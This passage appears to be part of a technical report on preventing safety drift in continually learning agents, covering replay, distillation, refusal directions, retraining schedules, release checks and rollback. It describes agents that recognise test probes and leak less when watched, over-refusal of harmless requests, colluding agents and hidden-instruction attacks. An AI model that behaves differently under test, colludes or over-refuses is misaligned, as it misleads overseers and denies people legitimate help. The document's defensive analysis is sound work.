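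An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if it has never seen that question. Suppose its true leak rate has risen to 5%, but it recognises 60% of the probes and leaks on only 2% of those. The measured rate would be 3.2%, and the CUSUM described above would take about four times as long to raise the alarm. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns of a similar problem with providers, who could detect unusual audit queries and send only those to the model they claim to serve.

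Probes that resemble ordinary work are harder for the agent to recognise as tests. The company could take real negotiations, change the product and the figures, and insert the question about the reserve price where a seller might ask it. It could then compare the leak rate on these probes with the rate when real sellers ask. A higher rate in real negotiations would show that the probes underestimate the risk. It would not prove that the agent recognises the probes as tests, because real sellers may be more persuasive.

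## Replaying earlier training and protecting weights

A company that finds its purchasing agent leaking can train it on refusals again. It can also use replay to try to prevent the leak, by mixing old refusals into every update. Training then minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + β · L_old(θ)

Here L_new is the loss on the new data, L_old is the average loss on examples from earlier training, and β sets how much those examples count. The company can store the examples or generate them with a saved copy of the reference policy. In the two-weight network described earlier, replay with any positive β finds the weights that satisfy both tasks. If the new data reward what the constraint forbids, the refusal settles at β/(1 + β), the same compromise as with elastic weight consolidation (EWC).

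The result depends on which examples the company keeps, how many it mixes in and how often it draws each one. The company could draw them all equally often, or focus on those the agent has begun to get wrong, just as AlphaStar trained more often against opponents it had begun to lose to.

The company must also choose whether to train the agent to give one fixed refusal or to give each possible next word the same probability as the reference policy did. A fixed refusal can correct a reference policy that sometimes leaked, whereas the second method, called distillation, copies the leaks too.

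### Fixed answers or the original model's answers

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested the two kinds of answer separately and together. They used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, to which they added the same 500 safety examples. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request worded like an attack with a helpful answer. The loss was

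L = L_task + β · L_answers + α · L_logits

L_answers is the loss on the stored answers. L_logits is the mean squared difference between the trained model's logits (the scores it converts into word probabilities) and the original model's. Setting α and β each to 0 or 1 gives four kinds of training. The table shows the final models' results, averaged over three task orders. XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, so refusing them is a mistake.

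| Model and training | Harmful requests answered | XSTest refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, no replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, stored answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, original logits | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral, both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, no replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
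| Llama, stored answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama, original logits | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama, both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Distillation kept both models close to their original behavior, so Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests. Replaying stored answers made Mistral far safer than the original, but it then refused two thirds of the harder harmless requests. Llama had refused most of those from the start. Fine-tuning without replay removed much of Llama's excessive caution but also weakened its refusals of harmful requests, while every form of replay preserved the excessive caution.

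Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without replay, so a company that tested only the new skills would miss the over-refusal.

The effects of stored answers and distillation don't simply add up. On Mistral, stored answers cut harmful compliance by 68.6 points without distillation and by 39.6 points with it. Most of this 29-point gap is unavoidable, because distillation had already lowered the rate to 46.7%, so stored answers could cut it by at most 46.7 points. Over-refusal is better evidence that the two interact. Distillation alone raised Mistral's XSTest refusals from 2.8% to 7.9%, but lowered them from 28.0% to 17.3% when added to stored answers.

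At β = 1, each replayed example also counts several times as much as a new one, because the loss averages new and replayed examples separately within each batch. A smaller β might have caused less over-refusal, but the study didn't vary it. In two of Mistral's task orders, using both signals, the study did test a mixture in which harmless requests made up 50% of the 500 examples instead of 30%. This lowered refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by 11 to 15 points and raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points.

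Without replay, Llama's final rate of harmful compliance depended heavily on the order of the tasks, ranging from 19.6% to 52.1% across all six orders. With both replay signals, it ranged from 0.8% to 2.1%. Without replay, science questions raised the rate to only 10.4% when they came first, but the two orders that ended with them averaged 47.7%. A company that tests an update on a fresh copy of its agent could therefore underestimate the damage the same update would do after several others.

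### Refusal directions can move without harm

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts at one layer. They compared the final direction with the original using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the direction hasn't moved. For Mistral, the cosine was 0.976 after distillation, 0.737 without replay and 0.718 after training on stored answers. The direction moved furthest in the models that answered the fewest harmful requests. A monitor that flagged any rotation would have flagged these models along with the ones that had become less safe.

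They then removed each model's own refusal direction from its hidden states and counted the refusals that disappeared. In Llama, this eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model and 71% in the distilled model, but only 6% in the model trained on stored answers. Refusal in the last model may depend on other directions or on another layer. The test used 60 prompts and one layer per model, so it can't determine which.

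### Comparing replay with other protections

Distillation looks much better in Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, who gave Llama-2-7B 10,000 examples of safety training and then fine-tuned it on ordinary tasks. The table gives the average attack success rate and the task score after training on mathematics or on code:

| Method | How it protects refusals | Attacks, maths | Score, maths | Attacks, code | Score, code |
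|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 24.8 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | Copies the safe model's logits on stored requests | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.5% | 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | Replays refusals, with a brief unlearning step before each update | 0.2% | 22.0 | 0.0% | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that would raise the loss on stored refusals | 0.9% | 22.6 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
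| Learning without forgetting | Keeps final hidden states on the new data close to the safe model's | 2.7% | 20.4 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| MagMax | Merges two versions, keeping the larger change to each weight | 16.0% | 22.8 | 9.3% | 14.6 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to important weights | 44.8% | 23.8 | 8.7% | 8.5 |

Distillation through dark experience replay left Mistral answering 46.7% of harmful requests. This result most likely differs from that of Alssum and colleagues because the two teams copied different models. Alssum and colleagues copied a model they had just trained to be safe, while Ruellan and Benavides-Prado copied a Mistral model that already answered half of the harmful requests. A company should therefore repair its reference policy before using distillation to preserve it.

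After training on mathematics, EWC did worst on attacks, and it had by far the lowest score on code. This suggests that its penalty was too weak for mathematics and too strong for code. The smaller differences in score are less meaningful. For example, the code test has 164 problems, so scores of 20.7% and 18.9% differ by only three problems.

A-GEM acts only when the gradient on the new data, g, opposes the gradient on the stored refusals, g_s. It then replaces g with

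g − (g · g_s / ‖g_s‖²) g_s

In the two-weight network, the gradients first conflict at the second step. From then on, A-GEM blocks any change to the first weight, and the agent learns the delivery task using the second weight. A-GEM does less well when the new data contradict the constraint. When Alssum and colleagues put harmful answers in a tenth of the mathematics data, attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time on the model trained with A-GEM, compared with 2.3% on the one trained with dark experience replay.

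Learning without forgetting requires no stored requests, but its attack success rate jumped to 55.6% when 20% of the data was harmful. The study reports identical rates for this method at 0% and 10% harmful data on all three tasks. One set may have been copied by mistake, so the method could start to fail when less than 20% of the data is harmful.

### Which refusals to store

Replay can work with few stored examples. In the same study, when a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, dark experience replay kept the attack success rate to 3.5% with 50 stored examples and 2.3% with 250.

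Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked which examples help most. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples, and a scoring model rated the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 4. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm more than the other kinds of safe answer they tried. The best methods also spread these refusals across different categories of harm:

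| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Refusals spread across categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Careful selection helps most at around 150 examples, where random selection would need about 200 to do as well. At 1,000 examples, it has almost no advantage. The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harm with 0.05% more data, but the figures match adding 100 examples to 20,000, which is 0.5%.

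Pham and colleagues also found that adding more examples made the model refuse more harmless requests. Stored refusals therefore look best when harmfulness is the only measure. Stored examples of helpful answers reduce harm less, but the results from Mistral suggest that they limit the increase in refusals of harmless requests.

### Choosing safer new data

A company can also leave out the new examples that do the most damage. The method in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) first discards examples with an unusually high or low loss. From the rest, it trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size.

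In their first test, they fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples each. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% for the copy trained on examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% for random examples and 5.8% for examples with moderate gradients. Many of the large gradients came from tasks with very short answers, which differ sharply from the model's usual wordy style.

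They then trained three models on four tasks in sequence and averaged the attack success rate over the stages:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Limiting the size of each update helped only a little on Qwen2.5, the only model on which this was tested, so the choice of examples matters as well as the update size. Bach and colleagues say that EWC made Llama less safe, but this table shows a small improvement. On a second set of attacks, EWC was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

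The method needs no stored refusals, but it increases computation by 51%. It may also discard what the company most wants its agent to learn, because a new and successful bargaining tactic is likely to produce a large gradient.

The filter's protection could also weaken as the agent drifts. If the purchasing agent reveals its price 1% of the time, a training example in which it does so produces a large gradient, and the filter will probably remove it. If other training has raised the rate to 50%, the same example produces a smaller gradient and may pass the filter.

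### Protecting refusal directions

Asif and Amiri add a penalty to ReFT, the training of hidden-state edits described earlier. The penalty applies to any part of an edit that lies along the refusal directions:

L = L_task + λ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

Here h is the hidden state before the edit, h′ is the state after it, and P keeps only the part along the refusal directions. After training on 10 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.85% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, compared with 70.5% after ordinary LoRA training. Its accuracy in mathematics was 67%, compared with 76% for LoRA.

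In this test, the only thing to learn was harmful, so any method that learned less would have looked safer. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the LoRA model had neither the hidden-state edits nor the penalty. A model with the same edits but no penalty would be a better control.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results suggest a further limitation. Preserving the refusal directions may help keep a model's original behaviour, but that behaviour includes answering some harmful requests and refusing some harmless ones.

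### Preparing a model for later updates

These protections work only if whoever updates the model uses them. A customer who fine-tunes a rented model may not. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* therefore changes the original training. Instead of the average reward r of the policy π, it maximises the lowest average reward of any policy Q within a KL divergence ρ of π:

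max over π of [ min over Q of E_Q(r) ], where KL(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ

The worst such Q multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(−r/λ), so bad answers become more likely. The paper treats λ as a setting to tune, which leaves the objective

−λ ln E_π[exp(−r/λ)]

together with the usual penalty for moving away from an earlier model. Suppose the purchasing agent earns 1 for a refusal and 0 for a leak, and λ is 0.2. Raising its refusal rate from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.009 to the average reward, but it raises the new objective from 0.82 to 0.97. Training therefore continues to push against leaks that an ordinary average would barely register.

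The paper reports that models trained this way lost substantially less safety in later fine-tuning. In another test, a mathematics model prepared this way and later trained to write code scored 22% higher on a mathematics benchmark than one prepared with the ordinary method.

But both the reward and the limit on divergence are averages over situations. If only one training negotiation in 1,000 includes a question about the reserve price, never refusing to answer it lowers the average reward by at most 0.001. To preserve the refusal, the company would have to include the question in training far more often than sellers ask it.

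### Constraints that nobody stored

Replaying refusals can change a model's behavior beyond the stored examples, which partly contradicts the common criticism that replay preserves only what someone thought to store. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored only harmful requests that the original model already refused, but training on those refusals also made Mistral refuse requests it used to answer. Harmful compliance was at most 2.5% for both models on three other sets of requests.

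However, all of these tests used openly harmful requests in English. The refusals also spread to harmless requests with similar wording, so the models seem to have learned to respond partly to wording. None of these studies tested whether replaying one kind of constraint protects a very different kind, and a rule about reserve prices may have little in common with refusing to help with a crime.

Researchers could test this by storing refusals from every category of harm except one and measuring how refusals in the omitted category change. Until someone does, the company should assume that a constraint without stored examples has little protection. Distillation has the same problem because someone still has to choose the questions, even though the answers are generated automatically.

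### Storage, privacy and outdated examples

The text of 500 short examples takes up little space, but the logits take up far more. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At two bytes per logit, storing the logits for 500 answers of 200 tokens each takes about 26 gigabytes. The company can avoid this by keeping a copy of the reference model and recalculating the logits during training.

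Real negotiations also contain sellers' names and prices, which the company may have promised to delete. Invented records would work for the refusals, because the seller's identity doesn't matter in them. If the company has already trained on real records, deleting them from the store does not remove their influence on the weights.

Stored answers can also become wrong. Suppose the company decides to share its reserve price with a trusted broker. Replaying old examples in which the agent refuses to tell the broker would then train it against the new rule at every update. If the company recorded which rule each example supports, it could find and replace the outdated ones.

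### Old negotiations with changed partners

Records of what worked against other agents go out of date in another way, when those agents change their behavior. In the earlier deadline game, waiting scored +1 against a bluff and −1 otherwise, so its average fell from 0.6 to −0.4 when the seller went from bluffing 80% of the time to 30%. If the company trains on equal numbers of old and new records, every record is accurate, but half reflect the seller's old behavior. Waiting then appears to earn 0.1 on average, so the agent learns to wait and loses money.

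Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed two corrections in a 2017 paper, *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. One gives each record the weight

w = π₂,now(b | s) / π₂,then(b | s)

where π₂ is the partner's policy, s the situation and b the action the partner took. An old record of a bluff gets a weight of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and one of a genuine deadline gets 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. The weighted average for waiting is then 0.8 × 0.375 − 0.2 × 3.5 = −0.4, which is correct for today's seller.

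The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a few records get most of the weight. Here 100 old records give about the same precision as 39 new ones. If the outcome depends on ten such moves by the seller, the weights multiply, and 100,000 old negotiations give about the same precision as eight new ones. The company would also need to know the seller's probabilities at both times. A developer who trains all the agents in a simulation can know them, but in a real market the company would have to estimate them from the seller's behaviour.

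The other correction tags each record with what the partner was like at the time, such as how far its training had progressed. The agent can then learn that waiting worked against the seller as it was last March but no longer does. A date could be a rough tag if sellers change steadily, but it would be less useful if each seller changes on its own schedule.

Tagging old records lets an agent keep practising its reply to a tactic that sellers have given up, without treating the tactic as current. Weighting the records to match today's sellers instead gives that tactic almost no influence, so the agent may forget how to answer it.

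The refusal to reveal a reserve price needs neither correction, because it is right whatever policy the seller follows. But the stored questions need updating, since sellers may learn to ask for the price in ways the old records don't contain.

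## Periodic retraining, release checks and rollback

Replay and weight protection limit the damage an update does, but the company still has to decide when to update its agent, which version to start from and whether to release the result. It could freeze the policy, update it continuously, retrain it on a schedule, or retrain it whenever an alarm sounds.

### Freezing the policy or letting it learn

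A policy with fixed weights and no notes can't drift, so the company can test it thoroughly once and rely on the results as long as the agent's work resembles the tests.

Behdin and colleagues argue that most deployed agents should keep learning. Their argument covers agents that can't reach the best possible policy but still receive a reward. A purchasing agent in a changing market, unlike a program that has solved checkers, always has more to learn. If it ignores its own results until someone orders a retraining, the company misses savings. In a simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusted, a frozen policy failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

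Behdin and colleagues also cite two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, learns from users' reactions in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. It showed 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders brought in over $30 million more a year after it began learning from live results. As described, neither comparison included a frozen copy of the same system, so some of the gain could have come from a better algorithm or a single good round of training.

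Behdin and colleagues answer the objection that fixed policies are safer by arguing that such policies either degrade unsafely or need people to intervene, which carries its own risks. But their argument depends on a reward that the company can trust, and the purchasing agent's reward does not include secrecy. They would also rather let the agent decide when to update itself. Waiting for human approval is useful when a constraint is outside the reward, because the company can then test what the reward leaves out.

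A different weakness of freezing is that opponents can study a policy that never changes. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026), an attacker repeatedly rewrote its strategy after reviewing its matches against a frozen agent. The researchers built eight versions of the agent. All eight got worse results in the early rounds, and most reached their low point between the second and fourth rounds.

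### How often to retrain

Suppose sellers ask the purchasing agent for its reserve price 40 times a day, each leak costs $250, and continued learning raises the leak rate by 0.1 percentage points a day. The daily harm then grows by 40 × 0.001 × 250, or $10, every day. Retraining costs $4,500, including tests, and removes the drift. If the company retrains every T days, its average daily cost is

4,500/T + 10T/2

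The first term is the cost of retraining and the second is the average harm. The sum is lowest at T = √(2 × 4,500/10) = 30 days:

| Days between retrainings | Retraining, per day | Harm, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $643 | $35 | $678 |
| 15 | $300 | $75 | $375 |
| 30 | $150 | $150 | $300 |
| 60 | $75 | $300 | $375 |
| 90 | $50 | $450 | $500 |

If the drift rate or the harm per leak were four times as high, the best interval would halve to 15 days. If retraining cost four times as much, the best interval would double to 60 days. Rough estimates of these figures are enough, because an interval half or twice as long as the best one costs only 25% more.

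An alarm is more useful when drift comes suddenly, as it did in the service agent that learned to grant refunds. Suppose a sudden change happens about once every 100 days and costs $600 a day until the next retraining. The best fixed schedule is then to retrain about every 45 days, at an average cost of $217 a day. An alarm that sounds nine days after the change, with about one false alarm a year, reduces this to about $102, not counting the cost of running the probes. The company should also set a maximum interval between retrainings, because an alarm can't respond to a change that the probes miss.

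Responding to every alarm can also be wasteful. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) point out in *When to retrain a machine learning model* that drift detectors do not factor in the cost of retraining, so they trigger it far too often when it is expensive. Their method forecasts the errors of the current model and a retrained one, and accounts for the uncertainty of those forecasts. It outperformed existing methods on seven classification datasets. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes an earlier method that also weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of keeping an outdated model.

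Regol and colleagues treat future data as independent of the decision to retrain. That assumption may not hold for the purchasing agent, because sellers may respond to each new version, so retraining can change the conditions it was meant to match.

### Which version to start from

Retraining from the current policy takes less compute than starting again from the reference policy and keeps what the agent has learned about the market, but it also keeps any damage that the tests missed. Suppose each monthly update lowers the refusal rate on a rare request by 1% of its current value, and no probe covers that request. After 24 consecutive updates, the refusal rate has fallen from 99% to about 78%.

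If every update starts from the reference policy, the losses don't build up in this way. This also avoids the order effect that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found, in which the same update weakened refusals more when it followed other updates. But a single update may do more damage, because it has to cover all the data since release.

Restoring the old weights isn't enough if the new training data come from the drifted agent. Its records may include profitable deals in which it leaked the price, and a reference policy trained to imitate those deals would learn to leak it too. The company would have to remove those deals from the data before retraining, and clean the agent's notes in the same way.

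When the budget allows, the company can train one version from each starting point and compare them. If the version trained from the drifted policy is no better at current negotiations, the company has little reason to accept its hidden risks.

### Retraining against opponents that adapt

When other agents adapt, retraining may restore performance only until they find another weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though amateurs could beat the adversary. It won by getting KataGo to misjudge stones arranged in a ring.

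KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the program's training, and the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues also ran their own defence for nine rounds, each time training the program against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved program. They then tested both defended programs against new adversaries. The table gives the adversaries' win rates. The program gets stronger with more search steps per move, and it plays at a superhuman level with 64 or more.

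| Defended program | New adversary's win rate | Program's search steps per move | Adversary's computing, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| More added positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 | – |
| Nine rounds, next adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 | under 5% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4% | 4,096 | under 5% |

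After nine rounds, the program still beat every adversary it had trained against, so forgetting doesn't explain these losses. It probably kept beating them because its training data included games from all the earlier rounds. It lost to new variants of the ring attack that a person would find no harder to answer than the earlier ones. Training from scratch may not help either. Tseng and colleagues did this with a different type of network, and the resulting program lost 78% of its games to an adapted adversary.

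Retraining did make the program harder to beat, as the 4% in the last row shows. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. The adversaries could also query a frozen copy of the program without limit, which a seller couldn't do with the purchasing agent. No later study appears to have tested whether a retrained Go program can withstand new adversaries.

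Network intrusion detectors, which sort traffic into harmless and malicious, face opponents who change tactics to avoid them. In *Adapting Under Fire*, Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) let a simulated attacker and a detector learn in turns. On one dataset, the attacker cut the detector's accuracy to 64% before the detector updated and to 78% afterwards. On the other, accuracy under attack was 68% both times. The updates also lowered the detector's accuracy before the renewed attack, from 97% to 92% on one dataset and from 98% to 86% on the other. These figures are for one of three attack algorithms, and accuracy under attack was broadly similar with the other two.

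Rivas and Piplai (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained four attackers to use different tactics and had the detector retrain after each one:

| Attacker | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy on mixed traffic | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 89.0% | 84.2% | 98.5% |
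| 2 | 96.2% | 34.8% | 60.4% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 7.4% | 56.4% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 94.5% | 4.3% | 44.7% | 92.4% |

Each retraining restored most of the accuracy but gave little protection against the next attacker. The very low accuracy after an attack probably exaggerates the effect on ordinary traffic, because accuracy was much higher on a mixture of harmless, malicious and altered traffic. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports that a defence in StarCraft II collapsed once the attackers had retrained under changed conditions.

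Training agents against each other can also make them more robust. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training one language model to hide malicious instructions in text while another learned to resist them. In separate tests, the defender's resistance rose almost steadily. However, that result is an average across tests, whereas Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries specifically to beat the finished program.

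Whether repeated retraining is worthwhile depends on how quickly opponents catch up. Suppose sellers need m days to find a weakness in each new version of the purchasing agent and then cost the company $600 a day. If retraining still costs $4,500 and happens every T days, with T at least m, the average daily cost is

600 + (4,500 − 600m)/T

If m is more than 7.5, the fraction is negative, so the company should retrain every m days, as soon as sellers catch up. If m is less than 7.5, retraining never pays for itself, and the company would do better to slow the sellers down, for example by limiting how often each can negotiate.

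### Checking an update before release

A retrained agent can be worse than the version it replaces, so companies test an update before accepting it. Lin and colleagues studied such checks in their trading agents. At each update, the agent proposed several new versions of its written skills, and an acceptance rule either saved one or kept the current version. The safeguarded rule required an improvement on validation tasks without a loss elsewhere. The researchers then tested all the proposals on tasks that had played no part in the choice:

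| Result | Open acceptance | Safeguarded acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that helped on unseen tasks | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Agreement between validation and unseen tasks | 56.9% | 55.8% |

If the first two rows are shares of the same decisions, the safeguards prevented 6.2 harmful updates for every 16.5 improvements they missed. They would then be worthwhile if a harmful update does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as an improvement does good. Leaking a reserve price could easily do that much harm. In a related comparison, safeguards were worthwhile because they raised the agents' scores on altered tasks by 1.42 points.

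Lin and colleagues conclude that safeguards work mainly by accepting fewer updates, not by finding better ones. The third row suggests that the safeguards also favored better updates to some extent, because rejecting updates at random would not have tripled the share that helped. But under either rule, validation results were poor predictors of performance on unseen tasks. Letting the agent propose four candidates instead of one produced better candidates but lowered scores on altered tasks by 1.46 points. With more candidates, the one that scores highest in validation is more likely to have done so by luck.

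The choice of test opponents also matters. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), card-game agents closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. That result comes from one training run per defence, but it is a reason to train a new adversary against each important update as well as replaying old opponents.

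After these checks, the company can release the update in stages, starting with a small share of the work and increasing it if nothing goes wrong. This reveals common faults quickly but rare ones slowly. If there are 40 questions about the reserve price a day, a version that handles 5% of negotiations receives two. It would need 95 days to receive the 190 questions needed in the earlier example to detect a rise in leaks from 2% to 5%.

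The company should also assign each seller to only one version. A seller that deals with both may learn a tactic while dealing with the new version and use it on the old one, which would hide the difference between the versions.

### Rollback and what it leaves behind

Rollback means replacing the current agent with an earlier version. Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback policy for this purpose, but they also advise treating saved models as evolving rather than fixed. To roll back, a company needs fixed versions, and its record of each should include the weights, the notes, the instructions and tools, and the exact model if a provider supplies it. If any of these is missing, the restored agent may not behave like the one the company approved.

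An agent that learns through notes may need only a memory reset. Deleting one bad note is the smallest repair, but the agent may have written other notes based on it. Restoring the memory to its state before the bad note removes those too, but also any useful lessons learned since. Waiting for the agent to correct itself is risky. When Lin and colleagues reversed a rule that their agents had learned, no method had a statistically reliable advantage over a non-learning agent in revising it.

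Rollback restores the agent's earlier policy but not the other agents' earlier behaviour. In the earlier example, rolling back would cut the leak rate with today's sellers from 12% to 4%, which is still twice the rate the company approved.

If a group of agents has started colluding, rolling back one of them may change nothing. In the game with eight agents, where four are enough for collusion to succeed, the other seven can keep colluding without the agent that was rolled back. The operators would have to reset several agents at about the same time.

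Rollback also can't take back a price a seller has already seen, cancel a signed contract or remove the agent's messages from another company's training data. The company should therefore test the restored version against current partners before relying on it, and change any secret that has leaked.

### Legal duties for systems that keep learning

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. An agent that buys steel probably would not count as one. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The article also requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, which would cover some kinds of forgetting.

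Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as it is in use. Where relevant, they must also analyse its interaction with other AI systems, so the duty can extend to co-adaptation. Under Article 43, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, even if the system makes them by learning.

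An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, the National Law Review reported that month. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. Under its guidance for devices that use AI, the manufacturer should describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but other changes may need one.

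Both systems therefore allow learning within limits set in advance. Such limits are easier to set for planned retraining on new data than for co-adaptation, where the change depends on what other agents learn to do.
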